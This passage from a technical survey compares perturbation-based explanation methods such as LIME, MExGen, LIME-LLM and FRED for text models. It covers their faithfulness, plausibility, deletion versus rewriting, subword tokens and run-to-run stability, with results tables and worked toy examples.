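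MExGen then works from coarse units to fine ones:

1. It splits the input into sentences, or into paragraphs if the input is very long.
2. It scores these units by removing or replacing some of them and querying the model.
3. It picks a few sentences, by an automatic rule or by asking the user, and splits them into phrases or words. For phrases, it follows the grammatical structure found by a parser, cuts until no phrase exceeds a maximum length, and merges some of the short ones again.
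4. It repeats the scoring with the new mixture of units.

C-LIME, one of the scoring methods, is a variant of LIME that sets the number of perturbed texts to a multiple of the number of units, for example ten per unit, instead of a fixed number in the thousands. It also perturbs only a few units at a time, so the perturbed texts stay close to the original text.

Suppose a document has 40 sentences of 20 words each. At ten queries per unit, scoring all 800 words would take 8,000 queries, while scoring the sentences would take 400. Splitting three of the sentences into words would then give 97 units, which would take another 970 queries to score.

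Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the scores by removing the top-ranked parts of the input, up to 20% of its tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, which groups tokens into clusters and gives every token in a cluster the same score. Higher numbers are better, but they can be compared only within a row.

| Task and model | C-LIME | One unit removed at a time | PartitionSHAP |
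|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBART | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBART | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD answers, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME's lead over PartitionSHAP is large for DistilBART, the smallest of the three models, and small for the other two. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave the Captum library's version of LIME the same sentences and phrases on XSUM with DistilBART, C-LIME still did better, so the units can't explain all of its lead. The way C-LIME samples must also matter, which supports the suspicion that GUTEK's advantage over LIME came partly from staying close to the original text.

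Working from coarse to fine can miss phrases that affected the output. If a sentence praises the plot and criticises the ending, and the two effects are +1 and −1, its direct score is 0, so a rule that splits only the highest-scoring sentences would not split it.

Removing few units at a time has a similar weakness. If two sentences state the same fact and the model needs only one of them, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so both get a score of 0. Coin-flip sampling sometimes removes both, so it would give each sentence a score of 0.5.

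A tool can involve the user instead of relying on a parser. *CafGa* (2025) lets people customise the attributions, and participants in its user study found the resulting explanations more useful than those of MExGen and PartitionSHAP.

### Sentences in a language model's prompt

When a language model answers from supplied documents, the question is often which source sentence an answer came from. ContextCite addresses this with a linear surrogate that uses the source sentences as explanation features. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) traces one particular sentence of the response to the prompt sentences that led to it. It proposes a method called ESCI and adapts LIME to sentences as a baseline.

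Their sentence-level LIME deletes random sets of sentences from the prompt, creating at most 1,000 perturbed prompts, and fits a lasso. In one version, the lasso predicts the log probability of the original response sentence. The other version needs only the model's text. The model generates a new response to each perturbed prompt, and the lasso predicts the BERTScore between that response and the original sentence. BERTScore compares two texts token by token using embeddings, so a paraphrase can still score well.

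They set the kernel width to LIME's default of 0.25, but their formula lacks the factor of 2 in the denominator. A prompt that has lost half its sentences therefore has a weight of about 0.25 instead of 0.5.

In the main test of faithfulness, two models wrote biographies from tables of biographical facts that had been turned into short sentences such as "The debutyear is 1993." For each explanation, the model then wrote one new biography from only the selected sentences and another from only the others. A separate model judged how far each new biography supported the original response sentence. The table shows the score for the selected sentences minus the score for the others, so higher is better.

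| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| The model's own rating of its prompt sentences | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words between prompt and response | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The LIME baseline did better than ESCI for both models. For Llama, the version with log probabilities did better still, at 0.149, and removing one sentence at a time gave 0.123. These differences are hard to interpret because the test doesn't fix how many sentences a method may select. Any sentence with a positive score counts as selected, and a method that selected the whole prompt would do very well.

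Rezaee and colleagues' main argument for ESCI is that it needs fewer queries than LIME. ESCI takes 20,000 queries to train and none after that, while their LIME uses 1,000 per prompt, so ESCI uses fewer in total after 20 prompts. But their prompts average about 15 sentences. At MExGen's ten queries per unit, LIME would need 150 queries per prompt, and ESCI would use fewer in total only after about 133 prompts. They did not test whether LIME would do as well with 150 queries per prompt as with 1,000.

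They also did not test LIME on words, so their results can't show that sentences are the better unit. Their biographical prompts are unusually well suited to sentence-level features, since nearly every sentence states a single fact.

In one of their examples, a single sentence contains three facts. The prompt for the baseball player Craig Paquette includes the line "The statvalue is .239 99 377", and another line explains that the numbers are his batting average, home runs and runs batted in. Llama wrote that he had an average of .249, 379 home runs and 999 runs batted in. A sentence-level explanation could give the line of numbers a high score, but that one score would cover all three numbers, so it couldn't show which number led to which error. The two sentences also probably interact, because the numbers mean little without their labels. A surrogate with one coefficient per sentence has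 to divide that joint effect between them.

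## Deleting, masking or rewriting the missing words

A surrogate gives a word credit by comparing f's outputs with and without that word, so the credit depends on what f receives in its place. The table shows how three models score "The food was not very good" when "very" is switched off, under different replacements. The toy model looks only at which words are present. The word-order model adds 1 for "good" but subtracts 1 if "not" comes directly before it. The third model, whose scores are invented, stands for a language model that reads the sentence roughly as a person would.

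| What replaces "very" | Text f receives | Word presence | Word order | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (original) | The food was not very good | −1 | +1 | −0.6 |
| nothing | The food was not good | −1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| a placeholder | The food was not UNKWORDZ good | −1 | +1 | −0.3 |
| a word that keeps the verdict | The food was not particularly good | −1 | +1 | −0.6 |
| a word that reverses the verdict | The food was not only good | −1 | +1 | +0.6 |

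The effect of "very" is the original score minus the altered one. For the third model, it is +0.2 when "very" is deleted, −0.3 when the placeholder replaces it, 0 when "particularly" does and −1.2 when "only" does. All four numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Deletion measures how much "very" softens "not good". The placeholder measures how f's score changes with an unknown word in that position. "Particularly" tests whether f scores "very" differently from a near-synonym, and "only" tests whether another word in the same position could reverse the prediction.

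### Gaps and placeholders

Deletion and the placeholder give the same result for the first model, as they did for the TF-IDF models that Anchors explained. This holds for any model that uses only single words and doesn't have the placeholder in its vocabulary. The results differ if the TF-IDF features include bigrams, because deletion creates "not good", whereas the placeholder keeps the two words apart. They also differ if the model uses character n-grams, because "UNKWORDZ" adds n-grams of its own.

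A transformer also uses each token's position. Deleting a word moves all later words forward, while a placeholder keeps them in place but adds a token with its own effects. *ICE*, by Basu and Chakraborty (2026), shows how much this choice can matter. Its test keeps the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, deletes or replaces the rest, and measures how much of the prediction remains. It then does the same with random sets of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation's tokens outperform, so 50% is chance.

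For attention-based explanations of GPT-2 on 100 sentences from film reviews, the win rate was 59.8% with deletion, 12.9% with an unknown-word token and 13.4% with a padding token. The explanations were the same in all three tests. Basu and Chakraborty say the last two figures are low because masking causes degenerate outputs in models that generate text token by token.

Some methods remove a word inside the model instead. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) describes a test that leaves the token in the text but stops all other positions from attending to it, so every token keeps its position. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) multiplies the token's embedding by zero, which is equivalent to replacing the token with a mask token whose embedding is all zeros. A method that can only send strings to f cannot use either option.

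### Having a language model fill the gaps

Two recent variants of LIME use a language model to write the perturbed texts. Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025), in *LLiMe*, object that deletion may produce texts that all fall into one class, which gives little information about where f's output changes. Their method generates texts that cover all the classes and may contain words that aren't in the original. Mihaila and colleagues object to free paraphrasing because it changes vocabulary, syntax and tone at once, so the surrogate can't show which change affected f's output.

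LIME-LLM therefore ties each perturbed text to one row of ones and zeros:

1. It chooses which tokens to replace.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes new words in those places and leaves every other token unchanged.
3. In ten of the 20 perturbed texts, the new words should preserve the label f predicted. In the other ten, they should push f towards a different label. For these, the prompt forbids synonyms of important words, because language models otherwise tend to replace "terrible" with "poor" rather than "great".
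4. f scores all 20 texts, and a linear surrogate learns to predict the scores from the rows. The weight of each text is the average of its word overlap with the original and its similarity in meaning.

One prompt produces all 20 texts, and an explanation takes about 23 seconds, compared with more than four minutes for LLiMe. With so few texts, the surrogate's penalty can shift credit between features, as it did for "not good".

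Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers with 150 correctly classified texts, 50 from each of three datasets. They used positive and negative sentences from film reviews in SST-2, only hateful or offensive social media posts from HateXplain, and only sentences labelled as grammatically unacceptable from CoLA.

The table below compares each explanation with the words people consider relevant. The first number in each cell is the ROC-AUC, the probability that a relevant word gets a higher score than an irrelevant one (0.5 is chance). The second is the PR-AUC, which depends more on the highest-scoring words. Integrated Gradients, unlike the other methods, needs access to the model's internals.

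| Dataset | LIME | LIME-LLM | LLiMe | Partition SHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.510 / 0.366 | 0.681 / 0.425 | 0.439 / 0.299 | 0.529 / 0.455 | 0.665 / 0.483 |
| HateXplain | 0.336 / 0.234 | 0.627 / 0.485 | 0.480 / 0.312 | 0.521 / 0.415 | 0.579 / 0.491 |
| CoLA | 0.255 / 0.210 | 0.598 / 0.457 | 0.391 / 0.261 | 0.544 / 0.393 | 0.540 / 0.402 |

LIME-LLM has the highest ROC-AUC on every dataset, with gains over LIME of 34%, 87% and 135%. Its PR-AUC is the highest only on CoLA, and on SST-2 it is lower than Partition SHAP's. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, possibly because safety filters blocked the paraphrases, so its figure for that dataset means little.

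LIME-LLM's lead over Integrated Gradients depends on which model does the rewriting. With GPT-4.1 in place of Claude, its ROC-AUC falls to 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain, below Integrated Gradients on both. With Gemini 3 Flash, it is 0.682 and 0.659. The combined similarity weighting also improves results less consistently than Mihaila and colleagues claim. Word overlap alone did better on CoLA (0.622), and similarity in meaning alone did better on SST-2 (0.697).

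### LIME's scores below chance

The 135% gain on CoLA compares a score of 0.598 with LIME's 0.255. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's low score to broken sentences, which they say provide no signal about grammatical acceptability. But an explanation with no signal would score about 0.5. A score of 0.255 means that LIME found a strong pattern in the wrong direction, ranking an irrelevant word above a relevant one about three times out of four. The score varied by only about 0.002 over 30 random seeds.

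A likely reason is that LIME explained the wrong class. According to its documentation, the LIME package lists the coefficients for class 1 by default. In CoLA's usual coding, class 1 is "acceptable", but all 50 test sentences were unacceptable. In HateXplain, class 1 is "normal" according to the dataset's Hugging Face page, but the test left out all normal posts. Words that make a post hateful would then get negative coefficients and end up at the bottom of the ranking. In SST-2, class 1 is "positive", so the ranking would be right for half of the texts and reversed for the other half.

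| Dataset | Class 1 | Texts tested | Expected ROC-AUC if LIME explained class 1 | Reported | With signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | positive | half positive, half negative | about 0.5 | 0.510 | (only half would need reversing) |
| HateXplain | normal | hateful and offensive | below 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.664 |
| CoLA | acceptable | unacceptable | below 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.745 |

This explanation fits all three results. Reversing the signs of all coefficients changes a ROC-AUC of x to 1 − x, so LIME would score 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, above LIME-LLM on both. LIME's true score on SST-2 can't be recovered from the average.

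Mihaila and colleagues say that they used the official LIME implementation with default parameters, but not which class they had it explain, so it is still an inference that LIME explained the wrong class. For CoLA there is another possible reason. Deleting most of a sentence usually makes it ungrammatical, so words that hold the sentence together can count as evidence for acceptability even if people mark them as part of the error. Such a reason is harder to find for HateXplain, since deleting a slur should make a post look less hateful. Rerunning LIME with the predicted class would settle the question. The LIME wrapper in ferret, a library of explanation methods, avoids the problem by passing the target class explicitly.

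### What the rewriter adds

Even a correct comparison would measure plausibility (agreement with people), not whether the explanation describes f. Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between the two for three language models on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. With about 400 texts per model, they could have missed a correlation below about 0.14.

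Rewrites that aim to flip the label can make an explanation more plausible but less faithful. Suppose a classifier has learned a meaningless shortcut and gives "Friday" a score of −1, the same as "dull". It gives "brilliant" +1 and all other words 0. For the review "A dull film, seen on Friday", deletion correctly gives both words a credit of −1. A rewriter set to produce a positive review would replace "dull" with "brilliant" but would probably replace "Friday" with just another weekday.

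| | Credit for "dull" | Credit for "Friday" |
|---|---|---|
| deletion | −1 | −1 |
| rewritten as "brilliant" and "Monday" | −2 | −1 |

For a model that adds up word weights, a word's credit is its own weight minus the average weight of its replacements. The rewriter doubled the credit for "dull" by replacing it with an opposite. People would mark only "dull" as relevant, so the second explanation matches their judgment better, but it hides that the model relies on "Friday" just as much.

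LIME-LLM's design makes this more likely. When it tries to flip the label, it preferentially masks words with "high prior attribution", such as strong sentiment words. Mihaila and colleagues also refined the prompts on development texts with marked relevant words, some of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had marked. Their main text describes the annotations for the SST-2 and CoLA test texts as human, but according to the appendix, a language model marked the words and two people verified them. That model was an earlier Claude, so the Claude rewriter and the annotator may mark the same words as important. However, Claude had no clear advantage in the scores. It was the best of the three rewriters on CoLA, but level with Gemini on SST-2 and behind it on HateXplain.

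A simple, useful control would be to train the surrogate on the labels the rewriter was supposed to produce instead of on f's outputs. If the resulting explanation agreed with people equally well, we could infer little about f from that agreement.

### Unnatural texts or confounded rewrites

The case for rewriting is that f's answers to broken text may have little to do with how it handles normal text. Deleting five words already changes a text's embedding enough for a simple classifier to notice, as Rychener and colleagues found. Grammar provides the clearest example. In "The boys is tired", the error is the mismatch between "boys" and "is". Deleting either word gives "The is tired" or "The boys tired", and both are still ungrammatical, so a classifier that judged grammar perfectly would not change its answer. Replacing "is" with "are" fixes the sentence and reveals what the classifier objected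 to. (This makes a reversed LIME score of 0.745 on CoLA surprising, which is another reason to rerun the test.)

One objection to rewriting is that the new words have their own effects on the output, which the surrogate attributes to the words they replaced. This can happen even if the rewriter isn't steered toward a particular label. Suppose the input is "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude", and f depends only on the word that describes the waiter. It returns −1 if that word is critical and 0 otherwise. If the rewriter replaces only "rude", the complaint about the soup remains, so suppose it chooses another critical word half the time. If it replaces both "cold" and "rude", no complaint remains, and it chooses neutral words.

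| Words kept | f's average output, deletion | f's average output, rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| "cold" and "rude" | −1 | −1 |
| "rude" | −1 | −1 |
| "cold" | 0 | −0.5 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

With all four versions weighted equally, deletion gives "rude" −1 and "cold" 0, while rewriting gives "rude" −0.75 and "cold" −0.25. The output of f doesn't depend on "cold". The word gets −0.25 because it influenced what the language model wrote about the waiter.

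Keeping the other words unchanged, as LIME-LLM does, doesn't prevent this, because the influence passes through the new words. The surrogate could also have features for the new words, much as ELI5's bigram counts cover words that become neighbours after a deletion. But most new words would occur in only one or two of 20 perturbed texts, too few to estimate their effects.

Random replacements avoid this influence. Basu and Chakraborty compared deleting tokens with replacing them with tokens from other texts, excluding replacements that suggest a label. They tested attention-based explanations of seven language models on four datasets. Replacement keeps the text's length but doesn't produce fluent text. For example, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" becomes "gorgeous a seductive an".

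| Model and dataset | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The first two rows show some of the larger differences. On short texts the median gap was 1.7 percentage points, and in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset both methods fell on the same side of 55%, the threshold for counting an explanation as at least weakly faithful. The choice of replacement therefore often matters little, but it can sometimes turn a good result into one below chance.

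Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) introduced FRED in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*. FRED scores a word by how much the average output of the model f drops when the word is missing. It either masks missing words or replaces each with a random word of the same part of speech and the opposite sentiment. They chose opposites because replacing "great" with "amazing" would probably not change the prediction. They decided against using BERT to fill the gaps because that made Anchors ten times slower without a significant benefit, and many of the resulting sentences were still meaningless.

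The explanations were tested by removing their highest-ranked words one after another and averaging the output of the model f across the removals. A lower average means the explanation found words that influence f more.

| Model and texts | FRED, masking | FRED, opposite words | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, restaurant reviews | 0.146 | 0.198 | 0.162 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB reviews | 0.204 | 0.328 | 0.295 |
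| random forest, tweets | 0.156 | 0.149 | 0.159 |

Masking did better for RoBERTa, a transformer, but the test removed words by replacing them with an unknown-word token, which favoured explanations based on f's response to that token. A test that replaced words with their opposites might have favoured the other version.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend testing explanations with at least two kinds of replacement and treating any disagreement as uncertainty. The same precaution makes sense when computing the explanation. If "cold" gets no credit with deletion but −0.25 with rewriting, the developer can check which words the rewriter put in before concluding that the soup affects f's output.

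## Faithfulness when the explanation and the model use different features

Suppose a classifier f returns 1 if a text contains the string "medic" and 0 otherwise, and LIME explains its output for "The medication eased the pain". Every perturbed text that contains "medication" scores 1 and the others score 0, so "medication" gets a coefficient of 1 and the other words get 0. The surrogate reproduces f perfectly on these texts, and most people would agree that "medication" is the relevant word. But f also returns 1 for "a comedic romp", which a reader would not guess from the explanation.

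This explanation has perfect fit and high plausibility but limited faithfulness. It names the right word but doesn't show which part of the word f responds to. The fit doesn't reflect this problem because LIME measures fit on texts with whole words deleted, where "medic" and "medication" always disappear together.

An explanation can also have some of the three properties without the others in other cases. In the example with the weekday shortcut, deletion gave "Friday" its full credit. This explanation was faithful and fitted f exactly, but people would find it odd. For the rule that needs three words, the single-word surrogate gave credit to exactly the words f used, but its R² was only 0.43.

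*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. When an explanation has legal consequences, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people which words matter, as in the comparison of LIME-LLM with LIME. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can directly observe how a model reaches its output. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

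### Recovering known features

One test uses a model whose features are known and checks whether the explanation finds them. In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews using at most ten words per review. LIME's explanations, which also listed ten words, contained on average more than 90% of the words the model used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A greedy method that removes one word at a time did poorly on decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect on the prediction.

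This 2016 result shows that LIME can find the right words when the model and the explanation use the same kind of feature, but not what happens when they differ. If the models had used bigrams, someone would have had to decide whether listing "good" counts as finding "not good". The measure also doesn't penalize wrong words, so if a model used only four words of a review, an explanation listing those four and six others would still score 100%. Ribeiro and colleagues also used 15,000 perturbed texts, three times today's default, and tuned LIME's settings by cross-validation.

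Even when the explanation and the model use the same features, the result can depend on how far LIME's samples are from the original input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) tested this on artificial numerical data. Three global features determined which region a data point belonged to, and local features determined its label within each region. LIME found the global features when it sampled widely and the local ones when it sampled ten times more narrowly.

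Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, planted the features through the prompt instead. He studied language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers rather than writing text. The prompt told the model to classify a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet". The smallest of the five models followed only 33.7% of these instructions. Such a test therefore requires checking first that f uses the planted word, since an explanation that assigns that word no importance may be right.

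Some of Delaunay's rules required only one of several code words. Shapley-based explanations recovered the interactions between these words in 57% to 82% of cases when computed from probabilities, and in 89% to 100% when computed from log-odds. They again did worse with probabilities because probabilities level off near 1. The scale of f's output can therefore matter as much as the choice of features.

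### Deleting the top-ranked words

Another test, comprehensiveness, deletes the words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much f's output falls. Sufficiency measures the drop when only those words remain, so lower is better. Neither measure requires knowing f's features, but the evaluator has to choose what to delete and how much.

Suppose a text has ten sentences of ten words each, and f adds 0.4 for each of two words in different sentences. A word explanation and a sentence explanation can both describe this model exactly. If the test deletes the ten words each explanation ranks highest, the word explanation removes both words that matter, and f's output falls by 0.8. The sentence explanation removes one whole sentence, which contains only one of those words, so the output falls by 0.4. The word explanation scores higher because the test favours explanations that assign the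 credit to less text.

A deletion test that counts the units deleted instead of the words can favour sentences. If every word of the text adds 0.01 to the model's output, deleting the top word lowers the output by 0.01 and deleting a ten-word sentence lowers it by 0.1, though the sentence explanation is no more faithful. The QUACKIE benchmark also favoured sentences, but because its correct answers were sentences.

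For the "medic" classifier, a word-deletion test can't distinguish an explanation that credits the whole word "medication" from one that credits only its first five letters, because deleting the word changes the output from 1 to 0 either way. Deleting only "ation" would distinguish them, since f would still return 1.

Delaunay's results show how far a deletion test can disagree with a comparison against words that people would consider relevant. The table covers his smallest model on two tasks, e-SNLI and judging the urgency of artificial emergency-department notes. The last column gives the share of top-ranked words that fall in the sentences he planted as medical warning signs, counting only notes the model classified correctly.

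| Method | Drop after deletion, e-SNLI | Drop after deletion, medical notes | Top words in warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 0.591 | 0.433 | 55–56% |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.464 | 50–52% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.453 | 48–49% |
| Random ranking | 0.195 | 0.056 | about 33% |

Ranking words by removing them one at a time matched the medical warning signs best, but only the random ranking did worse on the deletion test. This method can miss words that duplicate each other, just as it can miss duplicate sentences. The warning signs are the words the model ought to use, which may not be the words it does use, so matching them is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

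The deletion test isn't conclusive either. Delaunay also ran it in reverse, starting from an empty text and adding words in order of rank. In this version, removing one word at a time scored highest on e-SNLI, with 0.790 against 0.774 for KernelSHAP and 0.746 for LIME, but it was again the weakest of the three on the medical notes.

Both directions give f incomplete texts, so the output may change because the text looks strange. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) proposes testing with natural-looking rewrites that change the model's prediction. These rewrites address that problem, but the new words again have effects of their own.

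### What the ELI5 experiments show about fit

The tutorial for ELI5's *TextExplainer* measures fit in two ways on perturbed texts that the surrogate was not trained on. Accuracy is the share of texts for which the surrogate and f choose the same label. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares their probabilities. For one text, it is

$$\sum_c f_c\,\ln\frac{f_c}{g_c}$$

where $f_c$ is the probability that f gives to class c and $g_c$ is the surrogate's. It is 0 when they agree exactly. Both measures give more weight to texts close to the original.

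All the experiments explain one newsgroup post about kidney stones, which has 64 words and about 350 characters.

| What f uses | Explanation features | Accuracy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| compressed TF-IDF values of words and bigrams | words and bigrams | 0.99 | 0.020 |
| odd length or "medication" | words and bigrams | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| odd length or "medication" | the same plus odd and even length | 1.00 | 0.025 |
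| character n-grams | words and bigrams | 0.92 | 0.020 |
| character n-grams | characters, 5,000 perturbed texts | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| character n-grams | characters, 50,000 perturbed texts | 0.86 | 0.060 |
| character n-grams | characters, at most three changed per text | above 0.99 | 0.71 |

In the first experiment, the explanation also passed a deletion test. Removing six highlighted words, including "kidney", "stones" and "pain", lowered the probability of the medical class from 0.995 to 0.376. The tutorial doesn't compare this with removing six other words, so part of the drop could come from shortening the text.

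A surrogate can fit well on average and still make a large error. A second surrogate for the same model, a small decision tree that used only "kidney" and "pain", had an accuracy of 0.98 and a divergence of 0.038. It predicted that removing both words would lower the probability to about 0.65, but f returned 0.894. The tree's prediction is an average over perturbed texts without these words, and most of those texts were missing many other words too.

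#### A missing feature that lowers the fit

The second experiment uses the length rule from earlier, which classifies a text as medical if it has odd length or contains "medication". A surrogate could get close to the accuracy of 0.79 by always predicting "medical". If half of the perturbed texts contain "medication" and half of the rest have odd length, 75% belong to the medical class. This share is somewhat higher when texts closer to the original are given more weight, because they are more likely to contain "medication".

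The divergence is also about what we would expect from a surrogate that uses the word "medication" but not text length. When the word is missing, the surrogate's best prediction is 50%, while f predicts either 0% or 100%. The divergence for such a text is ln 2, or 0.69. If half the texts lack the word, the average is 0.35, close to the 0.33 in the table.

Adding the two length features reduced the divergence to 0.025. The text used in this run was one character shorter, but the improvement is much too large for that difference to explain. This confirms that the missing feature caused the poor fit.

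#### Wrong features that fit well

The next model is a linear classifier that uses runs of four and five characters. The word-based surrogate agrees with the classifier's label on 92% of perturbed texts and has the same divergence, 0.020, as in the first experiment. A developer who looked only at the divergence would have no reason to suspect the features were wrong.

The fit is good because the texts were made by deleting whole words. The classifier takes its character runs from inside words, with a space added at each end of the word. "Medication" contains 17 such runs, and deleting the word removes them all. Because the classifier adds up the weights of its runs, their combined contribution behaves almost like the weight of a single word. The match is inexact only because the text's vector is normalised and the result is converted to a probability.

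ELI5's character mode deletes single characters and attributes the prediction to runs of characters. It correctly found that only the first part of "medication" mattered, but with 5,000 perturbed texts its accuracy was just 0.56. Deleting single characters usually breaks up these runs. If every number of deletions is equally likely, a given run of five stays intact in about one text in six, by the same calculation as for rules that need five words. Deletion also creates new runs, such as "thy" from "they". Using ten times as many perturbed texts raised the accuracy to 0.86, but explaining this one prediction then took longer than training the classifier.

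Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that the estimated fit could be used to choose between kinds of surrogate. Here, someone following that suggestion would choose words, with a fit of 0.92, over the characters that f uses, with a fit of 0.56 or 0.86. The comparison isn't fair because each surrogate is scored on its own kind of perturbed text, and the effect of removing whole words is easier to predict than the effect of removing scattered letters. A fairer comparison would score both surrogates on the same texts, including some with only parts of words deleted.

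#### Perturbed texts that are too similar

When ELI5 changed at most three characters per text, f almost always kept the same label, so a surrogate could get an accuracy above 0.99 without learning which characters matter. The divergence of 0.71 showed that the surrogate matched f poorly. For the original text, f gave the medical class a probability of about 0.57, while the surrogate gave it 0.96. With the other classes combined, these two probabilities alone produce a divergence of about 0.72.

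Poor fit is therefore a useful warning, although it doesn't identify the cause. The word surrogate had no feature for the length rule, while the character surrogate had suitable features but too few perturbed texts. Increasing the sample can help distinguish these cases, because more word deletions would not let a word surrogate represent odd length. Good fit is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the surrogate predicts f on the kind of text it was tested on. In those texts, the features f uses may always vary together with the ones in the explanation.

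### Subword tokens and word scores

A milder version of the character problem occurs when a language model splits a word such as "unwatchable" into three tokens. LIME can still remove the whole word, but other methods score each token and then have to combine the scores.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) adds up the SHAP scores of all tokens that overlap a word. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to get sentence scores. The choice between adding and averaging can change which word ranks first. Suppose f returns −1 if all three tokens of "unwatchable" are present and 0 otherwise. Each token then has a SHAP score of −1/3, so the word's score is −1 if the token scores are added and −1/3 if they are averaged.

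| How the tokens get their scores | Each token | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | −0.33 | −1 | −0.33 |
| deleting one token at a time | −1 | −3 | −1 |

Deleting all three tokens of "unwatchable" changes the output by 1, which matches the sum of the tokens' Shapley values or the average of their single-deletion scores. If "dull" is one token with a score of −0.5, averaging the Shapley values would wrongly rank it above "unwatchable". Averaging is also wrong for single deletions if the three tokens contribute independently. Summing Shapley values works in both cases, provided the word doesn't interact with the rest of the text.

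Combining tokens can also discard information. *DePass* (2025), which computes credit from a model's internal calculations, gives "Catal" and "onia" separate scores. It suggests that a high score for one piece may show what triggers the model's memory of the whole word, which a single score for "Catalonia" can't show.

However, *The Query Channel* (2026) argues that splitting a text into more, smaller tokens enlarges the set of combinations an explanation method has to explore, so a fixed number of queries may recover less. ELI5's character experiment is an extreme example.

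Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, found that explanations tended to do worse on deletion tests when the model split words more often. They tested attention and gradient methods rather than LIME. In English, the multilingual model XLM-R split 26.1% of words, while its English counterpart, RoBERTa, split 7.6%. Across model pairs, the gap in comprehensiveness had a correlation of −0.79 with the gap in the share of words split and −0.91 with the gap in average tokens per word.

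These correlations rest on only six pairs, three from each of two model families. The XLM-R pairs had larger gaps in both splitting and model size, so the correlations can't separate their effects. A more convincing experiment gave XLM-R the tokenizer of a French RoBERTa model. For attention-based explanations of French texts, comprehensiveness rose from 1.09 to 1.39 times the random baseline, closing more than half of the gap to French RoBERTa's 1.57.

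Part of this difference may come from the test rather than the explanations. A multilingual BERT model splits the Spanish word "desagradable" ("unpleasant") into "desa", "grada" and "ble", while Spanish BERT leaves it whole. A test that keeps the top 10% of tokens could keep "desa" and drop the rest of the word. Zhao and Aletras found that the differences changed with the share of tokens kept. They also found no significant difference with "soft" tests, which weaken every token according to its score instead of keeping a fixed percentage of tokens.

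Delaunay compared word and token explanations. On his smallest model, their deletion-test scores were within 0.03 of each other for every method he tried. Each test deleted a percentage of the explanation's own units, rounded up. In a 20-word text, deleting the top 1% therefore removes a whole word in the word test but may remove only a fragment of one in the token test, which slightly favours words. Even so, the small difference suggests that words are a reasonable default for such models. Tokens are worth the extra queries mainly when someone needs to know which part of a word matters, as with names, numbers and misspellings.

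### Stability between runs and after small edits

If LIME gives a different explanation every time it runs, the explanation can't be a precise account of f, because f hasn't changed. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out that LIME always splits a text into the same words, so the variation comes from the random choice of which words to delete.

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured this variation with ELI5's *TextExplainer*. They compared explanations from 1,000 to 7,000 perturbed texts with explanations from the default 5,000. Average similarity was 82% and 84% on two collections of shorter texts, but 71.5% on the longer IMDB reviews. Explanations from fewer than about 4,000 perturbed texts were especially unstable on IMDB.

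The XAIFOOLER program searches for small edits that change the explanation as much as possible. It replaces less important words with similar ones, leaves the top-ranked words unchanged and accepts only edits that preserve the predicted label. In one description of symptoms, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third to eleventh in the explanation's ranking.

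On IMDB, 82% to 83% of the top five words stayed the same between runs on unedited text, and 72% to 75% stayed the same after adversarial edits. That is a loss of about 0.9 words out of five without edits and 1.3 with them, so about two thirds of the change would have occurred anyway. Some of the rest may be legitimate, since f can give the edited text the same label while relying on different words. A word can also drop out of the top five because of a tiny change in its coefficient if the next word's coefficient is almost as large.

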